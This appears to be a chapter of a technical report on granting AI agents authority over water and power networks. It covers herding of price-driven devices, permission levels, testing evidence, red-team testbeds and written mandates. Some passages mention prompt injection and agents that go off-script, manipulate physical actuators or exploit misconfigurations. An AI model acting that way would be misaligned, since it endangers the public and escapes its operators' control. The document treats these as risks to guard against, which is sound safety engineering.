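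Yang and colleagues scored controllers by their worst day rather than by CVaR. They simulated a year of pumping water to rooftop tanks in 20 tall buildings. The tanks also supply the fire protection system and should stay near half full. The risk measure combines how far the tanks are from half full with the load on the electricity supply. Each score compares a controller's risk with a benchmark, and higher is worse. A neural network trained on average performance had the lowest energy cost, 16 per cent below that of a simple controller designed for safety, but its worst-day score was 6.17, against 2.04 for the simple controller. Constrained reinforcement learning, which limited the expected risk, saved 10 per cent but still scored 4.60.

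An objective of minimising risk did not guarantee safety either. One controller with this objective planned four hours ahead, but it relied on a learned forecast of demand. It scored 6.19, where lower is better. When the researchers added heavy random noise to demand, its score rose to 41.2, much worse than the 11.0 of the network trained on average performance.

Their own method lets the neural network choose freely as long as the accumulated risk stays within a fixed multiple of what a trusted controller would have incurred. They prove that this bound holds at every step, under assumptions about how smoothly the system and its risks behave. They also prove that blending the two controllers' commands gives no such guarantee. With the multiple set at 1.4, the method saved 6 per cent on energy and scored 2.76. The demand data came from low-rise university buildings and was scaled up tenfold,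 so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The guarantee is also only relative to the trusted controller, whose own score doubled to 4.09 under the noisy demand, while the method's score rose to 4.36.

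## What happens when many optimisers act on one network

Suppose 10,000 homes in a town each have a 5-kilowatt battery and an agent that charges it when electricity is cheap. The town's transformer can carry 60 megawatts, and the town is using 20 when the price drops at two in the morning. Each agent checks that its 5 kilowatts will fit into the 40 megawatts of spare capacity, then all 10,000 batteries start charging together and add 50 megawatts. The transformer is now overloaded at 70 megawatts, even though each agent stayed within its own limit, because they all counted the same spare capacity.

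Water networks can fail in a less obvious way, because pressure losses don't add up linearly. Suppose two pumping stations with separate agents draw from one main. The pressure in the main is 50 metres of water when nothing flows, and it must stay above 20. The pressure lost to friction is roughly proportional to the square of the flow. One station drawing 100 litres a second lowers the pressure by 10 metres, to 40. If both stations draw that much, the pressure falls by 40 metres, to 10, though an engineer who had tested each station alone might expect a fall of only 20. If both stations pay the same night tariff, agents that minimise cost will pump together every night.

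### Many devices, one price

A shared price synchronises agents even when they do not communicate. Each one receives the same prices, works out the same cheapest hours and shifts demand into them. Engineers call the result herding, or a rebound peak, because the new peak appears in hours when demand used to be low.

New demand peaks also appear outside simulations. Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, cites a randomised British trial with 708 home installations on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. The average household's demand on the grid rose to a new peak at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent above its old evening peak.

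Simulations often predict far larger peaks, but most assume that charging does not affect the wholesale price. For *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (2026), Hirth reviewed 38 simulation studies of electric cars that respond to prices, and 34 made this assumption. He then simulated 100 German households, half of them with a price-optimised car. With fixed prices, the neighbourhood's peak rose by 260 per cent, after an adjustment for the extra electricity that the cars use. When he let 9.5 million such cars push up the national price, the peak rose by 5 per cent. For home batteries, the same change turned an 83 per cent increase into a 6 per cent decrease.

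The difference comes from the market. Charging in the cheapest hour raises the price of that hour until its neighbours are just as cheap, and the charging spreads out. Hirth derives a simple formula for what remains. Suppose national demand, minus wind and solar output, falls by r gigawatts an hour until the middle of the night and then rises at the same rate. Batteries that buy the cheapest power fill this V-shaped dip up to a level line. The filled part is a triangle of height D and base 2D/r, and its area equals the energy E that all the batteries take in:

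D²/r = E, so D = √(rE)

A neighbourhood with a share σ of the country's storage adds σ√(rE) to its load at the lowest point of the dip. It gets a new peak if this addition exceeds the gap between its old peak and its ordinary load at that hour.

With Hirth's German figures (r = 3.9 gigawatts an hour, E = 76 gigawatt-hours), D is about 17 gigawatts. In a neighbourhood of 100 homes, 50 batteries add 91 kilowatts to an ordinary load of 68, for a total of 159, just under the old peak of 169. If all 100 homes had batteries and the rest of the country stayed the same, the total would be 250 kilowatts, almost 50% above the old peak. The extra demand from one neighbourhood would hardly change the national price. The danger is therefore greatest where agents cluster, so a network operator has to count them at each transformer.

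These reassuring results also depend on Hirth's assumption that electricity retailers correctly predict their customers' charging and buy power for it in advance. He mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't. He also describes how forecasting errors can repeat. If the retailer publishes a price that makes one hour slightly cheaper, identical batteries all shift their charging to that hour. Once retailers expect the shift, that hour becomes the most expensive, and the batteries all move to a different one.

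### Prices and demand that chase each other

The same back-and-forth can happen within an hour if the price follows demand with a delay. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, analysed a market in which consumers receive the wholesale price but don't tell the grid operator how they will react. In the simplest version, the operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of the last unit needed to supply it. Consumers respond to that price, the operator sees the new demand, and the price changes again:

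λ(t+1) = c′(d(λ(t)))

Here λ(t) is the price in interval t, d(λ) is demand at that price, and c′ is the cost of producing one more unit.

Whether the swings die out depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market settles if

θ = max over λ of |ε_D(λ) / ε_S(λ)| < 1

where ε_D is the elasticity of demand and ε_S that of supply. Suppose demand has an elasticity of 0.8 (ignoring its sign) and supply one of 0.5, so θ is 1.6. A price 1 per cent too high cuts demand by 0.8 per cent. Suppliers would produce that much less at a price 1.6 per cent lower, so the next price is 1.6 per cent too low. The one after it is about 2.6 per cent too high, and after five intervals, or 25 minutes at five-minute prices, the error is more than 10 per cent. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, θ is 0.6 and the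 error shrinks to less than a tenth of a per cent in the same time.

The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The paper uses a more general measure of elasticity to show that a market with a θ of 2 still settles. A market just below the threshold may still be volatile. The paper's upper bound on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), so it is five times as high at a θ of 0.9 as at 0.5.

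They also simulated a day of five-minute prices. When only 7.5 per cent of demand ignored the price, volatility was 51 times that of the same market without real-time pricing. In a second market with different cost curves, where 70 per cent of demand ignored the price, the ratio was 2.3. A few price-responsive agents therefore do little harm, so we can learn little from a successful pilot about what happens when everyone has one. Better forecasting helped only slightly. Predictions from a weighted average of past demand failed to stabilise the simulated markets from every starting point once θ passed 1.05.

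This result differs from Hirth's, in which the response of prices removes the peaks, because the two models assume different timing. In Hirth's model, the price already reflects the batteries' response when it is set, whereas in the 2011 model of Roozbehani and colleagues, the operator learns of that response one interval too late. Agents that submit their intended demand as bids would move a market towards Hirth's case. The 2011 model also has no line or generator limits, so its thresholds illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates for a real grid.

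### Identical settings and the 50.2 hertz problem

Devices can also act together without a price signal. German rules from 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, recalls that solar power was negligible at the time. A high frequency means too much generation, so switching off was the right response for any one device.

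By 2011 about 9 gigawatts of solar capacity had the same setting, which would disconnect it from the grid at 50.2 hertz. If a large disturbance had pushed the frequency that high on a sunny day, all of it could have disconnected at once, turning a surplus of power into a shortage. The reserve for the whole European grid could replace only 3 gigawatts, according to the German economics ministry (BMWi) in *Grid-related ancillary services*. Frequency would then have dropped, and if it had reached 49.5 hertz, wind farms, biomass plants and other small generators with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts were set to disconnect too.

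The repair was simple in principle. New inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, reduce their output gradually as frequency rises. For old ones that couldn't do this, engineers spread the cut-off points over different frequencies. This meant changing one setting, but most systems needed a visit from a technician. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from Germany's technical forum for network operation, counted about 315,000 systems to change and estimated that the work would take about three years and cost 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 560 euros per system. pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* reports that the larger old systems have since been retrofitted.

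Generators also disconnected one after another in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The final report from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of many causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control.

If a vendor installs the same agent at thousands of sites, a shared model or default threshold could make them all react at the same moment, as the 50.2 hertz disconnection rule could have done with Germany's solar inverters. Remote updates would make the problem cheaper to fix, but a faulty update would also reach every site at once.

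### RAND's simulations of a partly automated grid

The agents discussed so far have all done the same thing. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, examines agents that act at different times and make occasional mistakes.

The model has two kinds of operator. Generators pay to produce power, aggregators gain from supplying it to consumers, and all of them incur a heavy penalty if total production and consumption don't match. At each step the program picks one operator at random to choose a new level of production or consumption. The operator is more likely to choose a level with a higher payoff, but it can still choose a poor one. An operator with AI can choose any level in the range, while one without AI can choose only levels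 close to its current one.

The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each kind, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each set-up. Their score for the whole system has a maximum near zero. With one or three AI operators of each kind, scores rose steadily and ended at around −15,000 on average. With six or more, scores in some runs fell to about −4.5 million, and no run that settled there recovered. These falls became more common as more operators had AI.

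Large mistakes caused the collapse. An operator with a wide choice occasionally made a very bad large move, and the next operator often couldn't compensate, because it was the wrong kind of operator or made a mistake of its own. Operators with a narrow choice steadied the system because their mistakes were small enough for others to correct. RAND's popular account attributes the collapse to operators without AI struggling to respond, but that is not what the working paper found. Faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to pick the best option did not produce the collapse. When the researchers restricted AI operators to nearby choices as well, the system settled at about −970,000, which was much worse than the best mix but avoided the fall to −4.5 million.

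"AI" in this model means little more than freedom to make large changes. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on, and their version of it produced the poor outcome even before they added any difference between operators. Their model doesn't include overloaded lines or cascades. It is decent evidence that large changes are risky when nobody can correct them, but it gives no usable estimate of how many AI operators a real grid can handle.

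### What the remedies cost

*Random delays* are probably the cheapest remedy, and the agents don't have to communicate. Suppose each of the town's batteries needs two hours of charging, and each agent waits a random time of up to three hours before starting. At the busiest moment, about two-thirds of the batteries are charging, which adds 33 megawatts and brings the transformer's load to 53 megawatts. But some owners miss the cheapest hour, so they have a reason to shorten the delay. The delay also doesn't depend on the transformer's rating, so 15,000 batteries with the same rule would bring the load back to 70 megawatts.

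*Ramp limits* restrict how fast a device may change its power. If each battery takes 15 minutes to reach 5 kilowatts, the fleet adds 3.3 megawatts a minute and other equipment has time to respond, though the total still reaches 50 megawatts. Roozbehani and colleagues note that ramp limits on consumers would also make prices less volatile, because they make demand less responsive. Ramp limits are a disadvantage when supply is volatile and a quick change in demand would help. Restrictions similarly reduced the performance of RAND's operators.

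*Limits that the network operator allocates* cap the total directly. With 40 megawatts to spare, the operator can allow each of the 10,000 batteries 4 kilowatts. If only half of them need charging, half the capacity goes unused unless the operator measures the network and keeps revising the shares. Such restrictions also reduce the batteries' value to the wider grid. Hirth points out that cars with less charging power, or without permission to feed power back, save less in generation costs and provide less reserve.

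*Coordination* can use the capacity more fully, because agents adjust their plans to one another. In *Formulation and Experimental Validation of Price-Based Control of Flexible Prosumers* (2025), the network operator and the owners of batteries and solar panels repeatedly exchange prices and planned power until their plans fit together. Without this exchange, the simulated batteries charged hard while power was cheap, and the voltage left its permitted range throughout the day. With it, the batteries sold energy early to make room for midday solar power, but the owner furthest from the grid connection still had to give up some solar output.

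Several experiments have tested whether learned controllers can do this with less central control. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) found that separately trained agents charged or discharged at the same moment, and that their combined power disturbed the voltage. Sharing information and adjusting each agent's action significantly reduced voltage violations. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) uses prices from the network operator and a tight limit on supply to make agents on a standard 34-node test network trade with their neighbours. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), each building's controller minimises that building's bill under a shared cap on total consumption. The cap applies only to average use, so a transformer would need a separate limit on its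 peak load.

### Granting authority to one agent among many

Electricity networks have never had the capacity for every customer to use their full connection at once. Planners rely on people cooking, washing and charging at different times. In Hirth's simulation of cars charging under fixed prices, the neighbourhood's joint peak rose from 30 to 66 per cent of the sum of the households' separate peaks. Agents can therefore make the old connection limits unsafe by drawing power at the same time, even if no customer exceeds their limit.

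A network operator that authorises one more agent therefore has to include the authority it has already given to others. For a single transformer the test is

B + Σ Pᵢ ≤ F

where B is the load outside the agents' control, Pᵢ is the most that agent i may draw, and F is the transformer's rating. The town with 20 megawatts of other load can authorise 8,000 batteries at 5 kilowatts or 10,000 at 4. If the night load rises to 30 megawatts in winter, each of the 10,000 can have only 3, so the grants have to allow for reduction later. Adding up limits isn't enough for the two pumping stations, whose combined effect is twice the sum of their separate ones. There the operator has to run a model of the network with both stations at their permitted maximum.

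The sum can be less strict if someone shows that the agents act independently. Agents that share a price signal, a software version or a cut-off threshold should be counted as one large device. The German case suggests a ceiling for such a group of 3 gigawatts, the size of the reserve, which equals the output of 600,000 batteries of 5 kilowatts each. Applying this ceiling requires a register of what each agent may do and which signals and settings it shares with others, including conventional devices with fixed rules. The network operator is best placed to keep the register, because a vendor has information only about its own fleet, and a cap on one agent's actions gives no information about what neighbouring agents will do.

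## Which actions an agent may take, and on what evidence

A network operator has to decide what each agent may do to the equipment. This is easier to decide for each action separately than for an agent as a whole. The same agent could be allowed to start pumps on its own, need approval to close a valve, and have no access to protection relays.

### Five levels of permission

- *Read.* The agent receives measurements but can't send commands.
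- *Recommend.* The agent proposes an action, and an operator who agrees enters the command herself.
- *Act after approval.* The agent prepares the command, and the equipment receives it once the operator approves.
- *Act alone within an envelope.* The agent sends commands without asking, as long as the network and its setpoints stay within agreed ranges, called the operating envelope.
- *Never act.* The agent has no route by which it could change the equipment, though it may still read and recommend.

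An agent that acts after approval looks much the same on an operator's screen as one that only recommends, but only the agent that acts has a link to equipment such as a pump. Software alone holds back its commands, so a bug or an intruder could start the pump without anyone's approval. Approving a command also takes less attention than entering it by hand. An operator who has to type in a tank level of 3.6 metres must read the number, but an operator can click "approve" without reading it.

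### Deriving the level from the action

Four properties of an action determine its level: how bad the worst outcome is, whether a later command can undo it, how long people have to intervene, and whether instruments show its effect. The last three combine into one test. People can correct a bad command if

time until harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to undo

The water level in the tank from the first section falls by 36 centimetres an hour after a wrong setpoint. If the tank has a metre of water to spare, harm is nearly three hours away. If an alarm sounds after 30 minutes, the operator needs 15 minutes to find the cause, and the pumps take 5 minutes to restart, recovery takes 50 minutes, so the agent can set tank levels on its own. An action fails the test if no instrument shows its effect, because the time to notice then has no upper limit. It also fails if no command can reverse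 the harm.

Whether an agent may take an action should depend on the worst outcome if the action fails. An unnecessary pump start might cost 2 euros in wear, which is permanent, but any utility can afford it. If the outcome could be serious, a person who can recognise a bad command should approve it first. If the reviewer can't recognise one, approval adds little, and the agent should have no access to that command.

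Here are the results for seven common actions on a typical network. The fourth, a solar export cap, is the most power a solar installation may feed into the grid.

| Action | Worst outcome | Can a later command undo it? | Time to intervene | Do instruments show the effect? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a pump | Motor wear, low pressure in the main it draws from | Yes, apart from the wear | Minutes to hours | Yes, within seconds | Act alone, with a limit on starts per hour |
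| Change the chlorine dose | A town drinks unsafe water | Not for water already in the pipes | Hours near the plant, days at the network's edge | Quickly at the plant, late at the edge | Act alone in a narrow band, otherwise after approval |
| Close a large valve | A burst main | No | Seconds | Yes, but too late | Act after approval |
| Change a solar export cap | Damaging voltage or an overloaded transformer | Yes, if it comes before damage | Seconds for voltage, minutes or more for heat | Yes, where the operator has meters | Act alone in a tested range, with a limit on total megawatts |
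| Switch a transmission line | A regional blackout, or the death of a repair crew | Not once other lines start to trip | Seconds to minutes | Flows, but not N−1 security | Act after approval |
| Cut off customers (load shedding) | The death of someone who relies on medical equipment | It restores the supply but doesn't undo the harm | Seconds in an emergency, hours in a forecast shortage | The megawatts, but not the harm | Act after approval; fixed relays handle the emergency |
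| Change protection settings | A fire or a death when a relay fails to trip | Not after the fault | None, because the error stays hidden until a fault | No | Never act |

An engineer can sometimes raise an agent's level of authority by changing the equipment. Suppose a large valve's motor is geared so that the flow in a two-kilometre main falls steadily from one metre a second to zero over two minutes. The pressure then rises by less than 2 metres of water, compared with 100 for an abrupt stop. The agent can't close the valve any faster, so closing it can no longer burst the main, and the utility can consider letting the agent act alone. The remaining danger is that a district is left without water, which develops more slowly.

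An agent might lower solar export caps freely but raise them only within a range that engineers have tested, because lowering a cap mostly costs the owner some income, while raising it can push the voltage too high. The limit on total megawatts is still needed because lowering thousands of caps together would cause a sudden shortage of power, the same risk posed by the German inverters set to switch off at 50.2 hertz.

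Doing nothing can be dangerous. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) describes how Californian utilities cut power to lines during high wind and drought to keep them from starting wildfires. In another case it describes, a woman climbed onto an energised transformer and operators had to switch it off quickly. An agent that needs approval for every disconnection could be too slow. One answer is to let it disconnect equipment without approval in a few specified emergencies but require approval to reconnect, because reconnecting could kill someone still touching the equipment. A padlock on the open switch protects repair crews better than any software permission.

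### Small permitted steps add up

Suppose an agent may change the chlorine dose by up to 2 per cent at a time. Twenty permitted rises in a row multiply the dose by

1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49

The dose is now 49 per cent higher, although no single command broke the rule. An agent that makes one change an hour reaches that level in less than a day. An agent with a cost objective is more likely to lower the dose than raise it, because chlorine costs money. Twenty cuts of 2 per cent leave 67 per cent of the original dose. In the earlier example, this would leave 0.25 milligrams of chlorine per litre after two days in the pipes, instead of 0.37.

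Human approval doesn't solve this, since each request looks as harmless as the last. The utility needs to limit how far the agent can move a setting from a fixed reference. If the reference dose is 1.0 milligram per litre and the agent must stay within 5 per cent of it, the dose stays between 0.95 and 1.05, however many changes the agent makes. The reference must stay fixed because, if the software resets it to the current dose every midnight, an agent that cuts 5 per cent a day will more than halve the dose in two weeks.

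An agent can stay within a limit on how far it may move a valve's setting and still wear out the valve if it keeps raising the setting one hour and lowering it the next. Equipment with moving parts therefore also needs a daily limit on the number or total size of changes.

Different actions can also add up to harm. Suppose two pumps supply a hilltop district and the agent may stop either one. Stopping one pump is safe while the other runs, but stopping both cuts off the district's water. A rule about the result, such as "at least one pump must be running", covers every sequence of commands that would stop both. It also covers two agents that each stop one pump, as long as both are subject to the rule.

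### Idaho National Laboratory's consequence assessment

Stewart and colleagues took a similar approach, starting from consequences, but covered only electricity. They described what could go wrong in a range of AI uses under each of ten types of attack on machine learning, such as false input data or tampering with a model's training. The ten types come from OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software weaknesses. Stewart and colleagues then judged the consequences by nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, the danger to people, the state of the equipment afterwards, the cost, and how hard it would become to reason about the system. They applied the same criteria to the consequences of not using AI.

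| Use | If the AI goes wrong | If the utility does without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on lines | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

Autonomous grid control here means real-time protection and repair of the grid. One paper includes a scenario in which false frequency data causes the software to split the grid when nothing is wrong. The paper concludes that software can send outage messages to customers without supervision, but that people should supervise an AI that controls a transmission breaker.

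Four researchers made these ratings by expert judgement, without estimating how often each failure would happen. They warn that a use they rate as moderate could be high on another system. Their list of attacks has no separate entry for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text change what a language model does. That is a serious gap for any agent that reads maintenance requests or emails.

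The criteria thoroughly cover the worst outcome and partly cover whether anyone can undo it, but they don't cover how long people have to intervene. Stewart and colleagues treat time mainly as a requirement on the AI, which must respond quickly enough to be useful. An AI that responds in a tenth of a second meets that requirement but leaves the operator no chance to stop it.

### The case for wider autonomy, and the case against

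Speed is the most common argument for letting agents act alone. Stewart and colleagues argue that grids are starting to exceed what people can process, partly because a data centre's demand depends on its computing load rather than on the weather or time of day. Manual work becomes a bottleneck in emergencies, and operators under strain make more mistakes.

Approval takes time even when nothing is wrong. Going by the figures reported earlier, CAISO's analysts spend about three and a half minutes on each outage request. At that pace, approving 1,000 commands a day would take 57 hours. Even at one minute each, it would take nearly 17 hours, and reviewers would give most commands little thought. A small water utility may have nobody in its control room at night, in which case its choice for night-time pumping is between an agent and a fixed rule.

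Conventional devices already handle the first seconds of a disturbance, which weakens the argument for using agents because they are fast. Agents are most useful over minutes and hours, when there are more decisions than people can make well. People can also correct many of those decisions, such as pump schedules, in time.

The Idaho ratings support the same conclusion. They rate the consequences of doing without AI highest for finding faults, where the software can help greatly without switching any equipment. For autonomous control, they rate the consequences of a failure higher than those of doing without AI. A utility could therefore get much of the benefit from agents that only read data and make recommendations.

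The main argument against wider autonomy is that people lose the ability to take over. Operators who seldom run the network by hand get worse at it, and they need that skill most when the agent has failed. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 per cent of respondents believed their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The survey concerned manual operation in general, so the result can't be attributed to agents, but it does mean that relying on operators to take over is a poor safety plan for most of these organisations unless they practise it. An agent with write access also gives attackers another way to reach the equipment.

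On balance, the arguments support wide autonomy for frequent actions that people can undo, and very little for rare actions with severe consequences. Staff shortages are a good reason to stop requiring a person's approval for every pump start, but they don't make a wrong line-switching order less dangerous.

### What the official guidance recommends

The most specific official advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

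The agencies are firmest about language models, which they think "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Safety here means physical safety, not cybersecurity. For AI in general, they advise utilities to limit active control without a human in the loop, which is weaker than a ban. They warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. In those cases, they want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human involvement. They also say that utilities should set performance thresholds below which control returns to conventional software, and that the operator should decide when to turn a vendor's AI features on or off.

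For agents that only read data, CISA and its partners prefer systems that push data out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection back in. The design of the network, rather than the AI software, then keeps the agent at the "read" level.

The guidance doesn't sort actions into levels or quantify any threshold, so two utilities could follow all of it and still disagree about whether an agent may close a valve. It seems compatible with a learned controller that adjusts a coagulant dose within guardrails, as at Drayton Valley, but clearly not with a language model that decides when to bypass a protection system.

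On 1 May 2026, the cyber agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance specifically on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It concerns agents built on language models, so it doesn't address most pump optimisers. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal summary, counts more than 100 recommendations. The agencies advise organisations to put human oversight in place first, then start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and keep reassessing them. One risk they describe is privilege, where an agent with more access than its task needs can do more damage if someone takes control of it.

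Privacy Guides Community (2026) quotes a stricter passage from the guidance, which advises organisations to use such agents *only* for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. This wording leaves no room to add other tasks later, as advice to start with low-risk tasks would. On this reading, a language-model agent may draft a maintenance plan but shouldn't switch a line, even after years of good results.

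In October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the US standards institute NIST published ten practices for incidents in which an agent departs from its instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that their examples include agents manipulating physical actuators, the devices that move valves and switches, in unauthorised ways. (The document calls AI "super intelligence" because a presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but any utility with a test programme can use the recommendation to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. On that assumption, a test rig with a forgotten connection to a real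 pumping station is a hazard in itself.

### How an agent earns wider authority

A new agent has no record on the network it will control, so utilities widen its authority in stages. CISA and its partners recommend starting on test equipment, then moving to realistic systems outside production that include real controllers, and only then to the live network. Stewart and colleagues add that the agent should first run alongside the operators for some months without acting, which engineers call shadow mode, and then recommend actions for people to approve. It takes over specific functions only after meeting criteria the utility set in advance.

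*Simulation* lets engineers create a burst main or failed gauge as often as they like without harming anyone. But an agent can do well in a simulator because it has learned the simulator's mistakes. Stewart and colleagues put the combined inaccuracy of simulated grid data at around 10 per cent, and note that simulations often leave out unusual cases the researcher didn't think of. A margin of 5 per cent that holds in every simulated run may therefore not exist on the real network.

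In *shadow mode*, the agent receives real measurements, including noisy ones, but its decisions are not carried out, so the trial cannot show their results. If the agent would let a tank fall to 300 cubic metres but the operators keep it above 400, the trial will never test how the agent manages the real tank at 300, however long it lasts. Engineers can partly make up for this by running the agent's proposals through a network twin, a computer model that predicts their effects. They also need to examine each disagreement between the agent and the operators individually, because sometimes the operator was wrong.

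*Narrow trials* give the agent real control where mistakes would do the least harm. A water utility might start with one pumping station, on weekdays, in mild weather and with an operator present. Drayton Valley's miniature treatment plant served the same purpose. The utility can then add night operation, the summer peak and a second station, one at a time, so that if performance drops, it knows which change to investigate.

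Success in one stage is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in conditions that stage didn't include. A trial in April doesn't test the agent on frozen pipes or August demand, so a utility shouldn't use it to justify extending the agent's authority to winter or summer.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes 1,416 test runs without a failure. It could be perfect, or it could fail occasionally and have been lucky. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

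(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 1,416 runs, the test can't rule out a failure rate of 0.21 per cent, which would mean about two failures a day for an agent that issues 1,000 commands a day. The true rate may be far lower.

By the same formula, a utility would need about 1.1 million commands without a failure, or three years of operation, to show that an agent issuing 1,000 commands a day fails less than once a year. In general, showing that an agent fails less than once in a given period takes a failure-free record three times as long as that period. A single failure during testing raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the utility would need a longer record.

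Stewart and colleagues suggest that an AI could move from human approval to automatic control once, for example, 99 per cent of its recommendations prove correct. An agent could demonstrate this with 299 correct recommendations in a row. That accuracy may be enough for a decision it makes once a week, but at 1,000 commands a day it allows ten errors a day. Most of those might be harmless, such as a pump that starts an hour too early, but the percentage doesn't distinguish them from a closed valve that bursts a main. A utility should count dangerous errors separately and set a much stricter target for them.

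The formula also assumes independent runs. Commands on the same day share the weather, the demand and the state of the network, so 1,416 commands from only 20 days may provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials. Twenty days without a failure leave an upper bound of 14 per cent on the share of days with one, or about one day a week. A new software version weakens the evidence further, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

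Deliberately testing an agent under rare conditions is more efficient than waiting for those conditions to occur. Suppose a main bursts on one day in 500. A 60-day trial has an 89 per cent chance of including no burst at all. If engineers simulate 300 different bursts and the agent handles every one, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in no more than 1 per cent of such cases. With one burst every 500 days, that is an average of at most one failure of this type in 50,000 days. No live trial could run long enough to show this, but the figure holds only if the simulated bursts are representative of real ones.

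Engineers can sometimes prove that an optimiser's plans satisfy the constraints, but for learned controllers and language models they depend much more on trials. Since practical trials can't rule out rare failures, the utility also has to limit the damage from each failure by keeping the envelope narrow and the actions reversible. Two failures a day are a nuisance if the worst permitted error costs 2 euros, but even three years without a failure aren't enough evidence to permit actions that could black out a city.

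### The Department of Energy's testbeds

Attackers look for inputs that make an agent fail, so a utility can learn little about how well an agent would withstand attack from its failure rate in ordinary operation. CESER (2026), the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, launched a testbed called Mjölnir in April with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Utilities and vendors upload AI models that support energy operations, planning or grid management, then run simulated attacks on them. The results indicate how likely a model is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker has compromised it. Because the models face comparable tests, a utility can see which of two products is more robust, and by how much.

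Stormbreaker, which CESER (2026) announced in July, extends this to language models and agents. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions, the tools it can use and the system it works on. Stormbreaker's first method, *configuration transfer*, changes one or more of these in a controlled experiment and measures the effect. This matters for any utility that plans to rely on someone else's test, because an agent that passed with read-only tools might behave differently once it can also write setpoints, or once a vendor rewrites its instructions.

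The second method, *limit discovery*, makes a scenario harder until the agent fails. Engineers might begin with one faulty gauge, then add a second, then a failed pump. If the agent copes with two faults but fails at three, the utility has a concrete reason to withdraw the agent's authority when the second fault appears, which a failure rate averaged over all the scenarios wouldn't provide.

CESER's two announcements describe methods but give no test results or pass marks. Stormbreaker is also meant to find out how attackers could use AI against power systems, so not every test on it concerns an agent that a utility might install. A utility that uses either testbed must still decide for itself how robust an agent must be before it may start a pump or open a breaker.

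## Writing an agent's authority as a limited mandate

Once a utility has decided what an agent may do, it has to record the decision in a mandate, a written grant of authority that names the agent, the equipment, the actions, the limits and the expiry. The mandate has to be precise enough for a simple program to accept or refuse each command without interpreting anything.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits written in a language-model agent's prompt aren't reliable enough on their own, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts and the model remains open to prompt injection. Ordinary software can enforce a structured list of permissions even when someone has tricked the model. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues,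 2026) takes a similar view of agents that do research on grids. It calls for defining permissions first and warns that physical requirements in a prompt can't replace numerical checks. The practices that US agencies published in October 2026 for agents that depart from their instructions are another reason to enforce limits outside the model.

### A mandate for a pumping station

Take the town from the earlier examples, whose tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and keeps 300 of them for fighting fires. Customers draw 100 cubic metres an hour, and two pumps can each deliver the same amount. A mandate for the agent that schedules the pumps could look like this:

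| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The water utility, through its shift manager |
| Agent | Pump scheduler, version 4.2, with a fingerprint of its software and settings |
| Equipment | Pumps P-101 and P-102 at Hill Road |
| Actions | Start and stop |
| Limits | Tank between 400 and 950 m³; at most six starts in any 24 hours, both pumps together |
| Suspension | The two level sensors differ by 20 m³ or more, or either one stops reporting |
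| Expiry | 24 hours after issue, through tokens that last 15 minutes each |
| Passing on | Not allowed |
| Fallback | The station's local controller runs the pumps from its own level switches |

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. Nobody can grant more authority than they have. The company that wrote the scheduler has no authority over the town's pumps, so a mandate from that company would give the agent none either.

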